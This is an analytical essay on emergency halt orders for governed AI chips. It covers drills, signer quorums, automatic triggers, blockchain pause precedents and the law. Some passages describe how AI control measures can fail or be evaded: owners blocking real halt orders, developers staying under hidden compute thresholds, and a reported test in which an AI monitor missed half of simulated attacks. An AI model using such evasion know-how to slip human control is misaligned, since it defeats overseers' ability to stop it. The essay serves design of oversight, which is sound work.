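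Single-stock halts have worked less smoothly. If a share's price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 single-stock halts in 471 shares and funds.

Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other shares. Traders struggled to price a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading, and several funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Some reopened and then hit the edge of the band again. The exchanges later changed how halted securities reopen.

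Each of those halts worked as its designers intended, but having so many at once caused problems. Narrow halts on chips could interact in the same way. A company might run a chatbot in one cluster, its search tool in a second and its safety filter in a third. If an order halted only the third cluster, the company would have to either shut the service down or run it unfiltered.

China's circuit-breaker rule for stocks lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rule from the next morning.

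The rule probably sped up the selling. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the index had fallen 5%. Once trading resumed, a further drop of two percentage points would close the market, which took a few minutes on 7 January. Two bad days can't prove this, since prices might have fallen as far without the rule. But the small gap between the thresholds looks like a mistake, and the US rule leaves six points between its first two.

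### Revoking certificates by the thousand

The CA/Browser Forum's rules for website certificates require action once a trigger is met, even if the danger is slight. A certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if somebody has stolen the certificate's key or if the check that the customer controls the site was unreliable. For most less serious problems, the authority has five days.

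Some customers of DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, prove that they control a site by placing a random code in its address records. In certain cases the rules require an underscore before the code, and in July 2024 DigiCert found that its software had been leaving it out since 2019. The error affected 83,267 certificates held by 6,807 customers. DigiCert thought the practical risk was negligible, but the rule still applied, and on 29 July the company gave them about a day to replace their certificates.

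Many customers could not replace their certificates in time. Operators of hospitals, telephone networks and other essential services asked for a delay, and Alegeus, a company that handles health-benefit payments, obtained a temporary court order to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert gave customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August.

A strict deadline makes sense because, if an authority could waive it for harmless errors, every customer would argue that its error was harmless. But the DigiCert customers had accepted the rule years before it affected them, mostly without reading it, and few had practised replacing certificates quickly. Governed chips would raise the same problem. A hospital that never expected its chips to stop will call its lawyers when they do, even if its government has agreed to the halt rules.

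So far the remedy has been to make certificate authorities practice. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and the CA/Browser Forum now both require them to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. Automation also helps, because a customer whose software already renews short-lived certificates every few days can replace one in minutes.

### How to rehearse a halt

The most realistic way to test a global halt is to carry one out, but that would cause the outage everyone is trying to avoid. Four smaller tests check much of what a full test would.

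| Test | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An order that does nothing, sent to every chip | Whether orders arrive, and how fast | The stopping code |
| A real halt on idle chips | The stopping code on each chip model and firmware version | Faults that need real work or a heavy load |
| A real halt on a rotating 1% of working chips | Whether real jobs stop and restart | Faults that appear only when all chips stop |
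| Simulated traffic to the licence servers | Whether they can cope with a million chips restarting | The chips themselves |

An empty order is easy enough to send every day. ControlAI points to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which carries a test message every hour. Even an empty order should go to a canary group first, because just reading a file crashed machines running CrowdStrike's software.

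A dishonest owner could let the empty orders through and block the real ones. To prevent this, the authority can encrypt every order so that they all look the same on the owner's network, and require a reply from each chip within seconds. The owner might still hold the messages back and try one on a spare chip to see whether the chip stops. Encrypting each copy for a single chip would make this much less useful, because the spare's copy might be a test and the others real.

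Idle chips are a good place to test the real stopping code. Large training clusters keep spares, and the authority could load test jobs onto them and then halt those jobs. This costs almost nothing, and the authority could do it within hours of every firmware update.

The drill on working chips is the one owners will notice. If a million chips are governed, drilling 1% a week means halting 10,000. The authority should pick whole clusters, as it would for a canary group, and give enough notice for training runs to save a checkpoint. Each order might expire after 15 minutes. If 40% of the chips are training and the rest are running inference, the drills would cost about $92,000 a week at the earlier prices, or $4.8 million a year. Nearly all of that cost falls on inference, so the owners of those chips should be able to choose a quiet hour. They shouldn't be able to opt out, because the chips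 that matter most would then go untested.

A drill should continue until the work is running again, because most of the damage from a faulty halt comes from a slow recovery. At $10 an hour, stopping a chip for 15 minutes costs $2.50, while a chip that needs more than a week of repairs costs about $2,000. The authority should therefore count every chip that failed to restart, and owners should report every job that restarted incorrectly. Staff should also practise sending a correction to a guarantee processor that has crashed, and can use a few chips set aside for this.

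Someone has to oblige owners to take part. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (*Alex Sobel's amendment*) that would give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems they run, in an AI emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a real shutdown, they could resume only once they had taken steps to reduce the risk and begun to monitor for incidents. Eleven MPs and ControlAI supported the plan, but the government had not endorsed it.

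### What a 1% drill misses

At 1% of chips a week, the drill covers the whole fleet in 100 weeks, a little under two years. This requires a rota, because if the authority drew a fresh random sample each week, about 37% of chips would still not have been tested after 100 weeks.

Even a perfect rota shows only that each chip can stop while the other 99% keep running. Some faults appear only when all the chips stop together. An issuer that can sign 3,300 licences a second needs three seconds when 10,000 chips restart, but five minutes when a million restart together, and chips that time out and retry will make the queue longer. Stopping 10,000 chips in a drill removes about 10 megawatts of demand, which has little effect on a grid, but stopping the whole fleet removes about 1,000 megawatts.

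During a drill, a company can also send its customers' requests to chips that are still running, which it couldn't do in a full halt. Nobody may notice, then, that a hospital's backup service depends on the same kind of governed chip as its main one. The authority might have the same problem. If its investigators examine evidence with AI tools that run on governed chips, a full halt would take those tools away when they are most needed, and a weekly drill would be unlikely to reveal this.

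ControlAI's proposed drill would find faults like these. ControlAI suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who doesn't comply. With notice, and at the same prices, the direct cost of shutting down a million chips would be about $3.5 million each time, or $7 million a year, which is not much more than the weekly drills.

The main cost of that drill is the risk that the chips won't restart. Even a 1% chance of a $2 billion restart failure adds an expected loss of $20 million to each shutdown. Five minutes is also too short to stop a large fleet safely, because the drop in power demand might need to be spread over ten. A full drill should probably last at least half an hour, which makes it more expensive.

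An authority could build up to a full shutdown in stages, starting with one week's 1% of chips, then stopping all the chips in a small grid region, then in a large one, and fixing any problems before each increase. A regional halt would test the grid and local backup services under realistic conditions, but the licence servers would need simulated traffic to represent chips in the rest of the world. Whether to go on to a full shutdown depends on how likely the authority thinks it is to need one. If it expects to order only narrow halts, regional drills are enough.

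### Known triggers, stale tests and false alarms

Anyone who knows the trigger can stay just below it. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOPs, a company can plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ or split a larger run into two that look unrelated. That may be acceptable, since the limit is meant to keep runs below it, but only if it is set low enough to leave a margin.

China's experience points to a worse possibility, that knowing the trigger in advance could hasten the danger. Suppose a rule halts all large training runs if a major state leaves the treaty. Developers who expected that state to leave would have a reason to add chips and finish early, or to copy their checkpoints to ungoverned hardware. These choices would be sensible for each developer, but together they would produce the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. A milder first step, such as shortening licences and freezing the size of existing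 runs, would weaken the incentive if the rule then allowed a delay before any halt.

Another defence is to publish a range instead of an exact limit. Every few months the authority could secretly draw a number between, say, 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs. It would add random digits to the number and publish a hash of the result, a code that nobody can reverse but that anyone can check once the authority reveals the number and the digits. Companies would then have to stay below the bottom of the range to be safe, and the authority couldn't change the limit to catch a particular company. But an honest company that strayed into the range could be halted by a limit it had no way of knowing, and a court may object to that.

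Tests also go out of date. If new firmware arrives every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, a weekly 1% drill reaches only 13% of chips before the next version replaces the one it tested, so the two-year rota never covers the fleet on any single version. It is better to divide each week's 10,000 chips evenly among the 72 combinations of halt type, chip model and firmware described earlier, which gives about 139 chips for each. If a fault hits 1% of the chips in one combination, a random sample of that size has a 75% chance of revealing it in the first week and a 94% chance by the second. Testing whole clusters would be less likely to reveal the fault, for the same reasons that clusters make poor canaries.

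The most serious objection is to automatic triggers, because they act before anyone has looked at the evidence. Suppose 400,000 training chips form 40 clusters, and software checks each cluster once a minute. If the software wrongly reports a violation once in a million checks, it will cause about 21 false halts a year. No method of detecting disguised training has come close to an error rate that low.

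The monitors also miss attacks. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, half were never caught and only eight were caught every time. If an automatic trigger relied on such a monitor, people would also need to look for violations by other means.

False halts are tolerable if they are small. A 15-minute pause of one cluster costs about $70,000, including lost work and restarting, so 21 a year would cost $1.5 million. If each alarm stopped all one million chips for 15 minutes, the halts would cost about $216 million a year, even if every restart went smoothly. An automatic trigger should therefore be able to pause a single cluster for a few minutes while it pages the responders, but a person should decide on any wider halt. If the responders don't answer, the default calculation favours keeping that one cluster paused, but after a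 halt of the whole fleet it usually favours letting the chips restart.

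## Who may issue an emergency order and how it is lifted

If people have to approve any wide halt, governed chips need a way to verify that approval. One stolen key or one bribed official should not be enough to stop a million chips, so the usual solution is a k-of-n quorum. Each chip stores a list of n recognised signers and accepts an order only if at least k of them have signed it.

### How a chip counts signatures

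Petrie and Aarne set out the check in a few lines of code. The guarantee processor holds a public key for each signer. When an update arrives with its signatures, the processor computes a hash of the file. It then goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any from someone not on the list of signers and any repeats from the same signer, and tests the rest against the public keys. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted k valid signers. Without the check for duplicates, one signer could sign three times and be counted as three signers.

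The number of signatures required, k, can vary with the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a value in a parameter file, within a range fixed beforehand, might require fewer signatures. This suits a halt order that consists of a short list of values. All the signers could approve the halting code and the permitted values in advance, and three of five could set the values in an emergency.

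Changing the quorum should require the most signatures. If three signers could install an update that changed who signs and how many signatures are required, they could give themselves every other power too. Dalrymple wants a "quorum to change the quorum", and would also let an update permanently rule out certain future policies. Signers could use such an update to limit every halt to 72 hours, but they could not remove the limit if they later regretted it.

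### Reachable signers and corrupted signers

Suppose the authority has five signers and can reach each one within an hour with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of reaching exactly i of them is C(5, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1⁵⁻ⁱ, where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from five. That gives 59.0% for all five, 32.8% for exactly four and 7.3% for exactly three. The table shows the sums of these probabilities and includes a larger group for comparison.

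| Quorum | Chance of getting the signatures within an hour | Corrupted signers needed to force a false halt | Absent or unwilling signers needed to block a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 4 | 4 |

Requiring four signatures instead of three from the same five people protects against one more corrupted signer, but it raises the chance of missing the one-hour deadline from under 1% to 8%. Adding two people as well works better, since 4 of 7 outperforms 3 of 5 in every column. However, it also adds two keys to guard and two people who might warn the target.

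Assuming that signers respond independently is optimistic. Signers in one time zone are all asleep at once, and a cyberattack serious enough to justify a halt might also take down their phones. If there is a 5% chance that something cuts off all five together, the chance of getting at least three signatures within the hour drops to 94%, and adding signers on the same phone network would not help. If the signers are governments that have to consult ministers, even a 0.9 chance that each signs in time looks high. At 0.5, the chance of getting at least three signatures is 50%, and the chance of getting all five is 3%. To respond that quickly, governments would have to give duty officers the authority to sign.

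If each of the five signers independently has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about one in 13,000. A quorum protects much less against mistaken orders, because three honest signers who read the same false report will probably all sign. The authority could reduce this risk by giving signers separate evidence, with one checking the chip records and another the inspector's power readings.

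If an operating licence needs signatures from k of n signers to keep a chip running, n − k + 1 refusals will stop the chip. If four of five people had to approve every renewal by hand, 8% of renewals would fail because people were away, so routine licences need automatic signing or a very low quorum. But a low quorum makes chips hard to stop by refusal, which matters when the signers are rival states.

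### When the halt is aimed at a signatory

By default, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would require every major state or bloc to sign each new ruleset, so any of them could veto a rule designed to hurt it. But agreement would be slow, and the state or bloc least worried about AI would effectively set the level of caution for everyone. The paper would let smaller states share one collective vote so that they have some reason to join.

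Expiring rulesets also let a single state demand concessions by refusing to sign the next version, because everyone's chips lock down if the current rules lapse without a replacement. That state's bargaining position would be particularly strong if it had secretly found a way to free its own chips. Letting a few states extend the old rules removes the threat but allows the secret extensions mentioned earlier.

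Requiring a majority for extensions only partly solves the problem, because two of three approvers can withhold their signatures and make demands of the third. Another remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. The details of such a system still need research.

The alternative is to require only k of n votes. The paper predicts that major states will insist on holding enough votes to block a change alone, and gives that number as n − k. The correct number is n − k + 1. If four of five votes are required, for example, a state with one vote cannot block a change because the other four are enough to pass it.

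Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, run the system, and A and B discover a prohibited training run in C.

| Approval rule | Can A and B stop the run? | Can A and B stop C's chips without good reason? |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign a halt | No, C refuses | No |
| Any two can sign a halt | Yes | Yes |
| A licence from any one bloc keeps a chip running | No, C licenses its own chips | No |
| Any two can sign a halt, within limits that all three agreed in advance | Yes | Only within those limits |

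The paper suggests the third rule to prevent abuse of licences. It does prevent abuse, but it also makes a halt against a major state impossible unless that state agrees. A and B could instead refuse to extend the current ruleset, but an extension works on every chip, so they would have to let their own chips lock down to stop C's.

The last rule, a precommitted emergency rule, seems the most workable. C uses its veto when the three blocs set the limits, for example that a halt may cover only training, may last at most 24 hours, and requires two kinds of evidence. According to the paper, states may accept the risk of being outvoted if they are unsure which of them will be outvoted. A state with a clear lead in AI would have a much better idea, and would probably ask for tight limits or something in return.

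C also controls its own networks and could block the order, so a halt would depend on licences. Large training runs in C would need a licence signed by A or B. C's AI industry would then depend on a rival's servers every day, which C may find harder to accept than a halt.

### A power to pause and nothing else

A small group can act quickly. One way to make that safe is to let the group pause activity but not rewrite the rules, and to have the pause end automatically unless a larger group confirms it.

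Blockchain services have used this pattern for several years. They run on smart contracts, which are programs that hold customers' money and can be changed only through a fixed procedure. That procedure is often a vote among holders of the service's token, which takes days and is too slow to stop a theft that can take seconds.

Lido pools its users' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to earn rewards. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a committee in which any three of six members could pause withdrawals for 11 days, but only once and only before a fixed date. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes the replacement, which has no expiry date. A committee can pause only the contracts assigned to it. It can't choose the length of the pause, end it early or move any money. After it pauses a contract, it loses its power over that contract until a full vote restores it. Each committee also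 has to send a test transaction at least once a year or lose its power altogether.

Each pause now lasts 21 days. According to the 2026 proposal, also called *CircuitBreaker*, this allows five days for a vote, five for a second vote if too few people take part in the first, four for a compulsory wait, and seven for analysis and preparation. The pause has to last longer than the slowest decision that could confirm it. If the states behind governed chips needed a day to prepare, a day to vote and a spare day in case the vote failed, the small group would need a 72-hour pause.

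Under *LIP-28*, the same six people at Lido can also make a pause indefinite, so that only a vote can end it. This takes five signatures and is possible only when a governance dispute has moved the system out of its normal state. If each member is reachable with probability 0.9, the chance of getting three signatures is 99.9% and the chance of getting five is 89%. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes sense because it is less urgent than the initial pause and can do more harm.

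Nobody triggered Lido's older mechanism in its first three years, so it caused no false halts. But those years also provide no evidence of how well it works in a real emergency.

A time limit on halts can be evaded by issuing successive orders that cover the same chips. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, the rules for a family of blockchains built on top of Ethereum, ends every pause after three months and forbids another unless an official resets the mechanism. But a pause can cover one chain or all of them, so someone could pause one chain and then pause all of them just before the first pause expired, nearly doubling the time that chain is paused. A group could likewise prolong a halt on governed chips by halting a cluster, then its site, then its country. The limit should apply to the total time each chip has been halted under all orders combined.

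Optimism can also pause without waiting to reach signers. OP Labs' *Calling psp_executor to pause* explains that two companies keep pause orders that the signers have signed in advance, so one authorised employee can activate them. However, this means that one corrupt person could cause a false halt. The method might suit a 15-minute pause of a single cluster, but for a whole fleet it would defeat the purpose of a quorum.

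### Compound, Kelp and Balancer

Compound, a lending service, had no way to pause the part of its system that failed. On 29 September 2021, an update introduced a bug that let some users claim far too many of Compound's COMP tokens. The founder, Robert Leshner, said nobody had controls to switch the payments off, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Every change required at least seven days of review, voting and waiting. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the delay was meant to stop anyone rushing malicious code through.

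Within hours, a member proposed disabling the payments temporarily. Voters approved the proposal, but the member cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken outside services that claimed the tokens automatically. A repair that avoided this took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared. By the middle of the month about 200,000 tokens were still missing, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Tally, a newsletter on blockchain governance, had valued a slightly smaller loss at about $60 million.

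The seven-day safeguard had not caught the bug, since the faulty update passed by 729,781 votes to none, and it then delayed the repair. Tally suggested a fast-track vote with shorter delays and a higher approval threshold, similar to a quorum that varies with the type of order. But the cancelled proposal shows that even a quick pause would have caused damage elsewhere.

A pause limited the loss at Kelp, another service for pooling ether. On 18 April 2026 an attacker stole 116,500 of Kelp's tokens, worth about $292 million. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that Kelp's emergency signers froze its main contracts about 46 minutes later, which blocked two more attempts. Bitcoinist reports that those attempts would have taken another 40,000 tokens, worth close to $100 million.

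The pause therefore saved about a quarter of what the attacker tried to steal. Rekt's *KelpDao* points out that the first theft was a single transaction and the money was gone before enough people had signed. No human quorum could have stopped it. A response that takes 46 minutes would also be too slow to stop a theft of model weights that takes 27.

Galaxy reports that Kelp required only one verifier to approve transfers from other blockchains, and that its loss began when an attacker deceived that verifier with false data, without stealing its signing keys. A second verifier with its own source of data might well have refused to sign.

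In the same week, a committee for Arbitrum, another blockchain linked to Ethereum, froze about 30,766 ether that the attacker held there. Only a wider vote can release the money, according to Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The freeze affected one holder, but the committee had to temporarily replace one of the system's core contracts to carry it out. Even a narrow halt can require very broad powers unless designers build in a narrow tool beforehand.

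Each halt order should expire, but the power to issue one should last as long as the chips do. Balancer, a trading service, traditionally gave its pools of customers' money a pause switch for their first six months only. In November 2025, thieves mainly hit older pools whose switch had expired, while an automatic system suspended newer ones, ForkLog reports. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, the newer pools were suspended about 20 minutes after the first alert. Lido's yearly test is a sensible compromise, because only a committee that has stopped responding loses its power.

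A chip authority could combine these ideas by asking for more signatures as the possible damage grows. The costs below are calculated from the earlier prices, assuming the chips restart properly.

| Order | Signatures | Chance of getting them within an hour | Cost if the order is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one training cluster for 24 hours | 2 of 5 | 99.95% | $2.4 million |
| Stop all training for an hour | 3 of 5 | 99.1% | $6 million |
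| Stop every chip for an hour | 4 of 5 | 91.9% | $36 million |
| Change the ruleset or these limits | 5 of 5 | 59.0% | No fixed limit |

If only three signers answer when the whole fleet needs to stop, they can halt training immediately and keep trying to reach a fourth.

### Lifting a halt

Somebody also has to decide when the chips may restart. Suppose any three of five signers can issue a halt or cancel one. If one of the three who issued a halt changes their mind, they can join the other two signers and end it. But if issuing and cancelling each require four signatures, two signers who still want the halt can keep it in place until it expires. A mistaken halt is easier to reverse under a simple majority, and a time limit protects chip owners if the majority is corrupt.

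Before lifting the halt, the authority should check that its cause is gone. For a prohibited training run, it should confirm that the company can't resume from its last checkpoint. For a theft or a rogue model, it should confirm that the way in has been closed. Kelp made several repairs before it resumed normal service. It now requires four independent verifiers instead of one and waits longer before treating a transfer as final, according to Unlock Blockchain.

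The authority can usually restart chips in stages, because the danger has passed. Keeping a 10,000-chip training cluster idle for another hour costs about $100,000, so the authority can restart it slowly. After a halt of the whole fleet, idle chips cost about $34 million an hour, and some of them may be needed for urgent work. If 1% of chips restart first, 10% half an hour later and the rest half an hour after that, the delay costs about $32 million. If a failed restart would cost $2 billion, those stages are worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of one by at least 1.6 percentage points. With ten-minute stages, the required reduction is about 0.5 percentage points.

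Inference should generally be restored before training, because an hour of inference is worth more to users than an hour of training, and training is more often the reason for the halt. Compound restored its payments in a similar order. The first repair let users of unaffected markets claim their tokens again, and a later proposal dealt with the six markets affected by the bug.

Preparing the cancellation matters most when the halt was a mistake. On the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The system let one person send the warning, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

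The US Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that the agency that sent the alert had no plan for a false alert and no correction ready to send. Staff cancelled the warning within a few minutes, which stopped the system from sending it again but did not notify people who had already received it. Officials then spent time checking whether they needed federal approval to send a correction. The agency later required two people to approve each alert and wrote a cancellation message in advance.

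A halt order could go wrong in the same way, since withdrawing it from the servers would not restart chips that had already stopped. The authority needs a separate restart order, tested on every chip model. Signing this order in advance is risky, as it is with a correction to a faulty ruleset, so the authority should prepare it but leave it unsigned. The signers should stay on the phone until the first chips in the halt have either stopped correctly or restarted. Delivery should be easy because every owner will want to receive the restart order.

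### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA thinks nobody should have this power. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". In Reber's view, good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and a built-in switch creates such a weakness. He notes that CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars all contain NVIDIA's chips.

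Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak up, because a chip that a foreign government can stop is harder to sell abroad. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*.

Some of the objection doesn't apply to governed chips as their designers describe them. Reber mainly objects to a secret control that works without the owner's knowledge or consent. Dalrymple's specification, from six months earlier, rules out secret controls and requires the authority to disclose its policies. A quorum also means that no single stolen key is enough. The flexHEG papers propose these controls only for specialised AI chips. That would leave out most of the radar sets and cars, though a hospital's AI service might still run on a governed chip in a data centre.

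Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the encrypted messages. A halt order differs because it can stop a computation but doesn't reveal any data. Dalrymple requires this distinction, so the authority controls only whether the chip runs, and the owner must be able to trust that no future update will expose or alter their data.

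But the Clipper Chip also supports Reber's case. The government split each chip's key between two agencies, a quorum of two of two. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access without either half of the key, by exploiting a checksum that was too short. A quorum protects the keys, but an attacker who finds a bug in the code that checks the signatures doesn't need any signers. Every chip with the same firmware would have the same bug. Petrie and Aarne want signatures that quantum computers can't break for a similar reason, because an attacker who broke the signature scheme could forge every signer's signature.

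Chip makers already have some power to disable chips. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could sign firmware that disables the chip. But the owner would normally still have to install that firmware. A licence system removes that choice, which adds a danger that doesn't exist today.

Time limits in the chip can reduce the danger. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of stopping a million chips. If each attack causes $2 billion in losses, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If the chips reject any order to halt for longer than an hour and restart properly, an attack causes $36 million in losses and the expected loss falls to $360,000 a year. The attacker might find a way round the time limit too, so designers should build the limit separately from the code that reads orders. Time limits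 answer much of the objection, and the remaining risk is a good reason to keep halts short and narrow.

NVIDIA's alternative is optional software that the customer controls. It works well for finding faults and stolen chips, but an owner breaking a treaty would turn it off.

### What the law allows

No law in force at the end of 2026 seems to give any authority explicit power to order AI chips to stop. California came fairly close with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training or use of such models. The developer would have decided whether to shut a model down, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order.

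SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider whether shutting a model down could disrupt critical infrastructure. A chip authority would need a similar duty but would find it harder to carry out, because a developer knows its customers, while the authority may see only chips and computing jobs. It would have to ask chip owners in advance which jobs hospitals, banks and power grids depend on. SB 53, the narrower California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

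The federal Chip Security Act would require location checks and a study of ways to stop unauthorised use, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025). An older wartime provision of the US Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities, but no one has tested whether it covers an AI data centre.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power applies to models on the market, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an unfinished training run. The company would also have to carry out the order itself.

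The closest thing to a halt order already in force is a 2025 Texas law on electricity use. It requires new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts to be able to cut their demand when the grid is about to fail, and it lets the grid operator order them to do so. People in the industry call this a kill switch. But a data centre with its own generators could keep computing during the cut.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is a useful model for such a power. In a serious emergency, ministers can make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities, which might well include running a data centre. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. As with Lido's pause, a small group acts first and a larger one confirms.

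A law on chip halts would have to specify what courts may do during a halt. One of DigiCert's customers obtained a court order to delay the revocation of its certificates, and a halted company would surely try the same. If the five signers were in five countries, a court could forbid only the one in its own country from signing. The other four would still have about a 95% chance of producing three signatures within an hour. One court would therefore find it hard to obstruct the system, but a company halted by mistake would have nobody to sue in its own country. For that reason, the treaty would need its own fast appeal process and a fund to compensate owners for false halts.
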